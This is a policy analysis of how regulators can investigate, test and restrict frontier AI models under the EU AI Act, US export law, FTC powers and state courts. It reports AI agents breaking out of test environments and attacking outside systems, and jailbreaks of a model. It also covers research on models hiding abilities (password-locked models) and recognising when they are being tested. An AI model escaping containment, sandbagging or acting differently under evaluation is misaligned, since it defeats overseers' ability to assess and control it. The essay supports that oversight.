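Weak evidence should justify only a short restriction. A regulator with reason to suspect a problem might impose a suspension of up to seven days, during which it would share its evidence with the developer and carry out the steps it skipped. Any extension would require reasonable grounds, and withdrawal would still require a substantiated finding.

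Officials can always claim that a case is urgent, so someone other than the official who signed the order should review the order within days. The order against Fable 5 started near the top of the ladder. These rules would have allowed only a short suspension while testers made the missing comparison with weaker models.

### A top sanction that the regulator never uses

Firms may not believe a regulator will use a power they have never seen it use. A study of 96 Australian regulators found one group that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank, for instance, could take over banks but relied on persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns". These agencies appear to be counterexamples, but Braithwaite acknowledges in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that the data couldn't measure how effective they were. Some may have been persuasive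 because they were powerful, while others may just have let firms do as they liked.

An untested power is also fragile. Frontier developers can afford to challenge the regulator the first time it uses the power, and if one wins in court, or politicians force the regulator to back down, every other firm learns that the threat was empty.

A regulator can build credibility by using the middle steps routinely and enforcing its own deadlines, without shutting down a model for show. When a developer forces it to the top step, it can publicise the case, including the warnings it gave at each earlier step. The June order probably built some credibility, since OpenAI soon agreed to limit its release of GPT-5.6. But the order applied to a company that had given the government access to its model before launch. Other developers could conclude that cooperation offers little protection, which means a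 high $r$ in the game.

### A cooperative developer with a dangerous model

A developer may give the regulator all the information it has, agree that its model is dangerous, and still have no way to fix it. The regulator then has nothing left to persuade the developer of, and punishment would be unfair. This is the most serious gap in the theory as a guide to regulating AI, because Ayres and Braithwaite mainly wanted to explain how to make firms obey.

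Their book mostly answers this by separating deterrence, which makes harm unattractive, from incapacitation, which makes it impossible. It reserves incapacitation for firms that respond to neither moral appeals nor financial pressure, but a regulator can also restrict a cooperative developer's model without fining the developer.

Developers should still benefit from cooperating. If a developer explains exactly how its model fails, the regulator can write narrower conditions, and the developer should get a faster retest. Ayres and Braithwaite describe sanctions that a firm can shorten by helping to carry them out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, persuaded companies such as Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers who reported publicly on the companies' misconduct. Similarly, a developer could pay for testers whom the regulator chooses.

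This reply is only partly satisfying, because a suspension costs the developer the same income whatever the regulator calls it. The regulator can't reduce $r$ to zero while dangerous models exist, but it can make sure that a developer caught hiding the danger fares much worse.

### Does it work on real firms?

Ivec and Braithwaite (2015), in *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, list dozens of agencies that have adopted the approach, including regulators of aviation, gene technology and nuclear safety. They did not evaluate whether any of these agencies succeeded, and they note that some may have endorsed the principles without practising them.

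The most direct test comes from a survey about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC). Allan Fels, who chaired the ACCC until 2003, was famous for publicising enforcement cases, and large companies complained of trial by media. The researchers sent questionnaires to the 2,321 largest Australian businesses they could readily contact, and 999 (43%) replied in 2004 and 2005.

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, used firms' accounts of how they and the ACCC reacted to each other during investigations. They found little evidence that tit-for-tat happened. Where it did, there was a little evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, but none that it improved their attitudes to compliance. A "restorative justice" version of the theory, which puts more weight on dialogue and repairing harm, showed clearer effects on attitudes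 but none on behaviour.

Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, sorted 898 of the firms by their opinion of the regulator. About 46% saw it as threatening and not very fair or flexible, 35% as unthreatening, and 19% as both strong and fair. Firms that saw it as a threat did somewhat more to manage their compliance. Those that saw it as both strong and fair tended to have better compliance management and better attitudes, as the theory predicts. But a firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator.

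These results are modest, and the two papers don't independently confirm each other because they use the same survey. The firms described their own conduct, and a firm that already complied may have found the regulator fairer for that reason. The survey also concerned competition and consumer law, where a regulator can usually take its time. Perhaps the most useful finding for an AI regulator is that tit-for-tat was rare. An agency that wants to follow a ladder probably needs written rules and deadlines, because it may not follow one by habit.

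The effects may be weak because firms resent escalation when they don't accept the rule behind it. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) proposes that the strategy's success depends on whether the regulator can keep the law in line with what firms think is right. This hypothesis fits the June dispute over the reported demand for unbreakable safeguards.

### Recent proposals for AI

Some recent work on AI governance uses graded responses, though not always as advice to governments. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation in which a regulator can seek voluntary commitments, publish warnings, require safety reports, order audits, impose fines or open an emergency investigation. In one version, the regulator must wait three months before repeating a request for commitments and ten months before repeating a fine, but it can open an emergency investigation at any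 time. In another, a language model plays the regulator and must wait three months after any intervention. A real regulator could not wait that long, since the Fable 5 episode took about three weeks from release to restoration.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from the rules that financial regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis, such as capital buffers and stress tests. One layer of the proposed system passes reports from the people who find a problem, through a coordinator, to those who can defend against it. The other adjusts safety buffers as risks build up inside several developers at once, which a ladder that deals with one model at a time could miss.

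Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed a second, similar pyramid for a whole industry. It starts with self-regulation and ends with detailed government rules and automatic punishment. On the step above self-regulation, firms write their own rules, and the state approves and enforces them. California's SB 53 comes close to this, although the state doesn't approve the safety frameworks that developers write.

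The AI Act already gives European authorities most of the steps on an escalation ladder. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that they may in some cases also ask other companies to cut off access to a system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found eleven jurisdictions with an AI evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings. In the other ten, a case that reaches independent testing must then go to another authority before anyone can restrict the model against the developer's will.

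## Powers to demand information and test models

A regulator with reason to suspect a danger needs answers from the developer and often has to examine the model itself. In the EU, the AI Office can compel a developer to provide both answers and access to the model. In the United States, the FTC can compel answers, while CAISI tests models only when their developers agree.

### From a conversation to a test

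Under the AI Act, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before making a formal request. Such talks began before the Office could enforce the rules. The European Commission explains that developers of the most advanced models had to meet their obligations from August 2025, and that the Office spent the year before enforcement began receiving information and discussing compliance with them. In March 2026 an official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but that larger ones were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026).

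The next step is a request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act already requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline of its own choosing, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

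*Article 92*, in the same European Commission text, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. The Office may check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the answers it got under Article 91 were insufficient. It may also investigate the risks of a model with systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The second ground doesn't require an earlier request for information, so the Office could test a leading model as soon as it had consulted the AI Board about a credible report. This consultation with the Board, which represents the member states, is required in either case, and the article sets no time limit for it.

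Under Article 101, the Commission can enforce these powers with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. According to Mondaq, developers can face these fines if they ignore a request, give a misleading answer or obstruct an evaluation. The same limit applies to breaches of the Act's safety duties, so a developer can't reduce the maximum fine by lying about a breach, though it might still lie in the hope of avoiding detection. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

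### What changed in July 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to Articles 91 and 92, but the amendments strengthened the AI Office's powers over certain AI systems, including products that a developer builds on its own model. When the Office investigates such a system, it can inspect the company's premises and interview people. The articles on models contain no equivalent power. This could matter when a failure is hidden, because an engineer may reveal more in an interview than in a written reply that lawyers have edited.

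New procedural rules made more difference to testing. Article 92 mentions access to a model through an API and to its source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while testers interact with it. Testers may get as much access as the developer's own employees, or more. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

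The Commission may also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could see which weaknesses the testers were probing and fix only those. But without logs, the developer has no record of its own to use in disputing the results, so the testers should keep a full record and share it afterwards.

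When the rules were still a draft, the law firm CMS pointed out that these access powers were broad and that developers would be tightly limited in how they could defend themselves (CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026)). The Act mentions only interfaces and source code by name, but Article 92 also allows "further appropriate technical means and tools". This gives the Commission a good reply if a developer argues that it can't use procedural rules to demand weights.

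Outside experts can run the tests for the Commission. Before appointing one, the Commission has to consider the expert's ties to developers, including any contracts from at least the past 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, which is probably sensible because few people can test frontier models well and many of them have worked for developers. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel without a call for applications, which could save weeks in an urgent case.

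Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting any time the case spends in court.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler was well placed to know, as a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but the first must have been sent earlier, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that, according to a Commission spokesman, more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

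According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of questions. One set covered safety and security, independent evaluations, and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not publicly name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal talks. Much of this first round therefore concerned copyright and overdue paperwork rather than dangerous models.

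The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer into thinking a reply was optional. A company may decline to answer a simple request from the Office about an AI system, and risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect or misleading. But Article 91, which covers models, requires the developer to supply the information, so ignoring the request would be a serious risk.

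In October the Commission linked its questions to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. It held a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the Commission had asked developers, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Constantin reports that she listed the topics of the requests again in Dublin on 14 October without naming any company. Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, and the Commission confirmed this in November.

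In July, after both companies had briefed the Commission, an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", The Indian Express reported. Public accounts don't include details of what was missing from the volunteered documents that the Commission later judged insufficient.

A formal request can fix weaknesses in even a generous voluntary disclosure. When a company volunteers documents, it chooses what to include, and the fines for an incomplete answer under Article 91 don't apply. Voluntary documents also do less to prepare for a compliance test, because Article 92 allows one only if the information gathered "pursuant to Article 91" is insufficient. The Commission kept the option of a test open by sending formal requests.

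The AI Office has limited staff to read the answers. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The EU then added 38 people to monitor companies' compliance, according to the Financial Express article *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Some of them will presumably work on the copyright cases.

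By early December, more than three months after the first requests, the case was still at the question-and-answer stage. The Commission was not publicly known to have evaluated either company's models under Article 92 or fined anyone over the incidents.

### Does the Act reach a model still under test?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission has no power to investigate what happened during their tests, because the Act exempts pre-release testing unless it takes place in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are placed on the market, according to SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*.

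The definition of a general-purpose AI model may be a more serious obstacle than the exemption for testing. The exemption would no longer apply if the Commission persuaded a court that an agent that escapes and attacks a real company is being tested in real-world conditions. But Articles 91 and 92 would still cover only developers of general-purpose AI models, and on a literal reading an unreleased research model isn't one.

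A Commission official answered this objection in October. According to Punto Informatico, the official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The outlet adds that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

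The Commission's answer makes sense as policy, because a law meant to prevent loss of control would be much less useful if it did not apply when a developer lost control of a model before release. But the answer is harder to defend as a reading of the text. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for others to distribute or use, and a developer isn't supplying a model to anyone when its agent breaks into Hugging Face's servers.

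The Commission can get most of its answers without winning this argument. Both companies already sell models in the EU, and Article 91 lets the Commission ask for any information it needs to assess whether they comply. How a company contains its agents and checks their logs is also relevant to the security of its released models. A developer could reply that details of one research run aren't "necessary" to assess compliance. The argument would matter much more if the Commission tried to fine a company for its handling of the unreleased model, or demanded access to that model under Article 92.

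### What American authorities can demand

The FTC has broad powers to demand information. It can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena, when it suspects a violation. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to file special reports on their business, even without suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about companion chatbots. The Supreme Court has long allowed broad inquiries of this kind, holding in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) that an agency may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or just to make sure that it isn't.

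In an investigation of a hidden failure, the FTC would therefore easily meet the standard of proof for its first questions. Its position is weaker when a company refuses to answer, because it has to ask a court to enforce a civil investigative demand, and the penalty for failing to file a special report is only several hundred dollars a day. The AI Office can itself fine a developer millions of euros, although the developer can appeal.

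The FTC confirmed an industry-wide inquiry on 30 September 2026 and had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic as part of it by mid-October. The agency's usual legal grounds suit some reports about AI better than others. If a company told customers that its agents ran in sealed environments and its own logs show otherwise, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. A report that a model can help someone make a nerve agent is harder to fit into consumer protection law if the developer never claimed otherwise. The FTC could call the release unfair, but it would have to show that the release caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the model's benefits didn't outweigh it. It would also need outside experts to help with the chemistry.

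Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. If someone defies a subpoena, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute them for contempt. The four House members who asked the Commerce Department about Fable 5 in June did so by letter, which the department didn't have to answer. A committee can publish what it learns and pressure a company, but it can't test a model or order a developer to change one.

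CAISI, by contrast, can test a model but can't require a developer to allow it. A developer that expects a bad result can decline the test or offer access too limited to be useful. The voluntary arrangement has worked reasonably well so far because the large developers want to be on good terms with the government. It is least reliable when a regulator suspects that a developer is hiding something.

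Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Auditors come on a schedule and mostly check whether a company follows its own policies, so an audit is unlikely to settle an urgent claim about a new jailbreak. But it could help a later investigation. If an auditor has already confirmed that a developer keeps complete logs, investigators have a reason to trust those logs and to be more suspicious of missing records.

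### What each kind of access can settle

Legal power to test a model is only useful if testers can determine whether the reported capability or failure is real, which depends largely on the kind of access they get.

| Access | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public version | Whether a reported jailbreak works today | Whether it worked before a fix, and what the model can do without safeguards |
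| A version without safeguards, through an interface | What the model does for a user who gets past all the safeguards | What further training would add |
| The weights | How much further training draws out, and how the model behaves when testers change its internal state | What users have already done with the model |
| Logs and internal records | What happened in a past incident and who knew about it | What the model could do if someone asked in a different way |

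A regulator that demands the wrong kind of access can waste weeks. Testers can rerun a reported prompt within hours if they have the right version of the model. A new test of whether a model helps with a dangerous task takes weeks to build, since experts have to write the problems and agree on how to grade the answers. A trial of whether the model helps novices do real laboratory work can take months. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the trial ends, and the regulator would then have to decide how far the result applies to the new one.

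Even with enough time, testers may fail to draw out an ability that a model has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to perform well only when a prompt contained a certain password. Further training on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover the hidden ability fully without the password.

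This result is encouraging for a regulator that can train the model, and it is a good argument for the EU's broad access rules. Testers who can only send prompts might have concluded that the ability was absent. The study also found that the method can be unreliable without good examples, which may be unavailable if the model is better at the task than its testers. This is likely to be a growing problem with the most capable models. The researchers had also hidden the abilities on purpose, so the results don't establish how easily testers could recover an ability that a model had come to hide in some other way.

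### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that given one random example of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the study, now sits on the EU's scientific panel.

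Models sometimes say, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from its automated audits. The true share could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Developers have since released much more capable models, which are probably no worse at spotting tests.

Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way anyway. But suppose that a model does something dangerous in a share $b$ of real situations, recognises a share $w$ of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. The rate that testers see is then

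$$b_{\text{test}} = (1 - w)\,b.$$

If $b$ is 1% and the model never recognises a test, testers have about a 5% chance of seeing no dangerous behaviour in 300 independent runs. If it recognises 90% of tests, the rate they see falls to 0.1%, and their chance of seeing none rises to about 74% ($0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$). Without knowing $w$, the regulator can't tell how much evidence of safety a clean result provides.

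This problem affects tests of how a model chooses to behave more than tests of what it can do. A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can write one, whether or not it suspected it was being tested. If the model fails, the regulator has to consider whether it underperformed on purpose.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by copying tasks from real logs. They can also change the model's internal activity. When Anthropic suppressed the activity it associated with recognising tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some tests. The EU's procedural rules allow this kind of experiment, because testers can get permission to change a model's internal state. CAISI would need the developer's agreement to run one.

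### Inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, contains a much stronger power to check an unverified report. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The inspectors watch the exits of the suspected site while the two sides negotiate, and the state must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival. It can cover equipment or limit access to particular rooms to protect secrets unrelated to the convention, but it must then find another way to answer the inspectors' concern.

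The convention's Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive if three quarters of its 41 members (31 votes) vote against it within 12 hours. The EU's scientific panel, when full, needs the same number of votes to send an alert. Someone who worries more about missed dangers than false alarms would prefer the convention's rule, because it requires the votes to block action rather than to start it.

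No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal intelligence to justify it. If the inspectors find nothing, because the report was false or because the accused state moved the evidence in time, the accuser looks foolish and a guilty state can claim to have been cleared. Governments have also had less confrontational options. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited international experts to analyse samples on its own soil rather than request an inspection in Russia. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but the lack of requests is little evidence of that.

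An AI regulator has the advantage of not needing one government to accuse another, but it still risks a public failure, especially if it demands a famous company's weights and finds nothing. The AI Office reduced that risk in August by questioning many companies at once, so that receiving a request did not imply suspicion. It could do the same with evaluations. The organisation that enforces the convention has carried out thousands of routine inspections at declared sites, which attract little attention and give inspectors regular practice. Article 92 seems broad enough to let the AI Office test every leading model for systemic risk on a similar schedule, if it can find the staff. An evaluation prompted by a whistleblower would then attract less notice, and testers could compare its results with earlier ones.

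## Powers to restrict or withdraw a model

A regulator that fears severe harm may want to limit a model's use while testing continues. In 2026, the US Commerce Department did this with an export control, Florida sought a court order, and OpenAI limited a release at the Trump administration's request. The European Commission has powers to do this under the AI Act. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to get a chatbot taken offline within a day or so.

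| Route | Legal trigger | Earliest effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 93 of the AI Act | A serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation (for mitigation); "necessary and appropriate" (for a restriction or recall) | Days on a generous reading, otherwise weeks or months | No explicit power to impose interim measures |
| "Is informed" letter | An "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence will get the item | The same day | Remote use of a model may not be an export |
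| Court injunction in Florida | Likely success at trial, irreparable harm, no adequate alternative, and the public interest | Usually weeks or months | The danger has to fit a law that was written for something else |
| Data-protection order | A suspected breach of privacy law and an urgent need to act | The same day | It covers only personal data, usually in one country |
| Informal request | None | Hours or days | The developer can refuse, and the public may never learn the reasons |

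### Article 93 of the AI Act

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to meet its basic duties, such as those on documentation and copyright, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A restriction might limit the model to vetted customers. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as getting back or disabling what customers already have. The difference hardly matters if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can end everyone's access. If the developer has published the weights, it can take down the download page, but a recall is nearly impossible.

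Although the article calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. It can't switch the model off itself, and the Act doesn't provide for daily penalties that grow until the developer complies. Suppose Northmoor, the invented developer, has a turnover of €20 billion and makes €1.6 billion a year in EU sales from its model Heron. The maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be €600 million, or about four and a half months of those sales. That should be enough to get Northmoor to accept a suspension of a few weeks, but perhaps not a permanent withdrawal.

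The Commission must evaluate the model before it can order mitigation. The article sets no such condition for a restriction or recall, so on a literal reading the Commission could ask Northmoor to limit Heron on the day it receives a credible report. It would normally have to give Northmoor at least ten working days to respond first, but in an urgent case it can hear Northmoor later.

Northmoor would have a good argument against that reading. EU competition law explicitly lets the Commission impose interim measures when there is a risk of serious and irreparable damage and, at first sight, a breach of the law. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, contains a similar power. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models contain no such power, and a court might conclude that legislators left it out on purpose. The Commission could reply that an exception for urgent cases makes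 no sense unless it can act urgently.

Even a regulator with an explicit power might not use it quickly. The Commission opened a competition case against the chipmaker Broadcom in June 2019 and imposed interim measures that October. This was the first time it had used its power to impose such measures since the current competition rules took effect in 2004.

The AI Office can also act against a product, such as a chatbot, that a developer has built on its own model. Under Article 79, if an authority finds that a risky AI system breaks the Act, it gives the company up to 15 working days to correct the problem. The authority can provisionally restrict the product only after it has found a breach and the company has failed to correct it by the deadline.

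Binding commitments may be the quickest way to restrict a model under the Act. During a structured dialogue, the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. If Northmoor offered to limit Heron's chemistry answers to vetted laboratories, the Commission could accept without proving that the reported synthesis route works. Northmoor would avoid a finding against it and could keep selling Heron for other purposes.

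Only the developer can offer commitments, so this option doesn't work against a developer that denies there is a problem. The Act doesn't list breaking a commitment as grounds for a fine, although the Commission takes commitments into account when it sets the amount of a fine. Article 93 also doesn't specify when the Commission may reopen a case it has closed by accepting commitments. The Commission should therefore put an expiry date in its decision and state which new evidence would reopen the case.

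### "Is informed" letters

The Export Administration Regulations govern what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally changes them by publishing a rule, but it can bind a single company immediately with a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before announcing a broader public rule. In August 2022, for example, the department told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips there, and it published general controls that October.

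The letter to Anthropic was much broader than the chip letters, which concerned particular products and customers. It applied to every foreign national in the world. It cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department decides whether a risk is unacceptable, and doesn't have to show that anyone has diverted the item. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the public record gave the department some basis for concern, because the models were reportedly good at offensive hacking. But the firm found no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person regardless of country.

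The department could argue that a narrower order would have failed, because blocking users in China alone would not stop an intelligence officer in Beijing from opening an account through a company in Canada. This is a reasonable argument for checking who customers are, but a weaker one for cutting off an allied government that the department could easily have identified.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It lists informing a person that a licence is required as an example of such a control, which helps the department. However, the provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. The Anthropic order went through no interagency review, as the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, acknowledged. The department named artificial intelligence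 as a candidate technology in 2018 and might rely on that, but requesting comments on a very broad category is very different from identifying two particular models.

An export control also doesn't stop domestic misuse, such as an American using the model to attack an American hospital. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have kept selling the same jailbreakable model to Americans.

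### Is using a model remotely an export?

The order's legality depends largely on whether someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export. The regulations cover more than shipments. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, this counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

The simplest objection to treating access to a model as an export is that users receive only answers to their prompts, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release. BIS had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and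 companies had relied on them for years.

Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. This makes the department's position harder to defend, though it doesn't prove that BIS lacks the power, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

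The department's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a company asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. If a rival can reproduce much of a model from enough of its answers, then giving access to the model arguably amounts to releasing it slowly.

Harvard Law Review draws a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can sometimes recover the source code from the object code, with a lot of effort. The deemed-export rule nevertheless excludes object code, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough in the past to bring it under the rule. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because distillation can be automated and may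 transfer abilities that a rival would otherwise need years to develop.

Another argument is that the model's answers are themselves exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a working exploit written by Fable 5 might qualify. This argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic released the model, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter imposed the licence requirement on the models, and didn't specify any kind of answer or any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Most of what users ask a chatbot has nothing to do with cyber weapons. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government would have to justify a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block the dangerous answers. The legal dispute would then depend on how serious Amazon's jailbreak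 was.

The government has a much better case for controlling the weights, because anyone who obtains them has the technology itself. But this was probably the least useful part of the order. Controlling the weights wouldn't affect ordinary users of Fable 5, and it would bar foreign employees who work directly with them, possibly including people needed to repair the safeguards.

Judging by the public arguments, the department probably lacked the power to treat ordinary use of Fable 5 as an export. Its concern still makes sense, because a foreign intelligence service that can make the model write exploits doesn't need a copy of it. That is a good reason for Congress to extend the law to cover such use, with limits on when the department may use the power.

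The alternatives available in June were not obviously better. The Biden administration had put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. The Treasury can restrict some cloud services through sanctions, but the underlying statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish a temporary classification with technical thresholds, so every developer would know which models concern the government. Publishing one would take longer than sending a letter, but the government could prepare it before the next report arrives.

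Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, so it can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. If the court agrees, it will leave open whether the department has the authority to issue similar orders in the future.

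### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, took OpenAI to court instead. On 28 September 2026 he asked a circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, as part of a lawsuit that the state had filed against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, he wants the court to stop OpenAI from:

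- developing new models without independent safety guardrails
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT
- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is
- making ChatGPT seem human, for example by having it use first-person language
- prolonging conversations to keep users engaged

The motion cites the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, the attack on RubyGems and attempted hacks of US government websites. It also relies on an Axios report, published two days earlier, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of the incidents investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

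OpenAI replied that it was committed to working with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Days before the motion, it had announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

A Florida court grants a temporary injunction only if the applicant uses evidence to show four things: a substantial likelihood of winning the case, a likelihood of irreparable harm without the order, the lack of an adequate remedy such as damages, and a benefit to the public interest. The state has an advantage over a private applicant because Florida appeal courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power, as in *Ware v. Polk County* (2005). If the judge applies that presumption, the parties will mostly dispute whether OpenAI broke the law and whether the order would serve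 the public.

The requests about children's data and safety claims fit the lawsuit best because Florida sued under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a fairly ordinary law to use against a company that misleads parents about a chatbot. The state would have to show which statements were false or which data OpenAI collected unlawfully, but a judge can assess that without deciding how dangerous frontier AI is.

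The request to stop new models is much harder to fit into consumer law. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't deceive anyone buying ChatGPT in Florida, and training an unreleased model is not a sale. The state could argue that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe while knowing it was losing control of its agents. That might justify an order to correct the advertising, but not obviously an order to stop research in another state. The judge would also have to define "independent" guardrails precisely enough for OpenAI to know whether it was complying.

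Uthmeier argues in the motion that OpenAI wants to be restrained, claiming that the defendants have asked the government to "tie them to the mast". He also invited Altman to join the request if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down. OpenAI's public statements make it harder for the company to claim that any pause would be unreasonable. But supporting a slowdown by all developers is different from agreeing to stop while competitors continue, and neither amounts to admitting a breach of Florida law. The voluntary pause suggests that an order would burden OpenAI little for the moment, but it also gives the judge less reason to hurry.

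Uthmeier was running for a full term when he filed the motion, and his campaign promoted his cases against technology companies. A political motive is less worrying here than it was with the Commerce Department's letter, because he can't impose the restriction himself. He has to publish his evidence and persuade a judge, and OpenAI can respond before any restriction takes effect.

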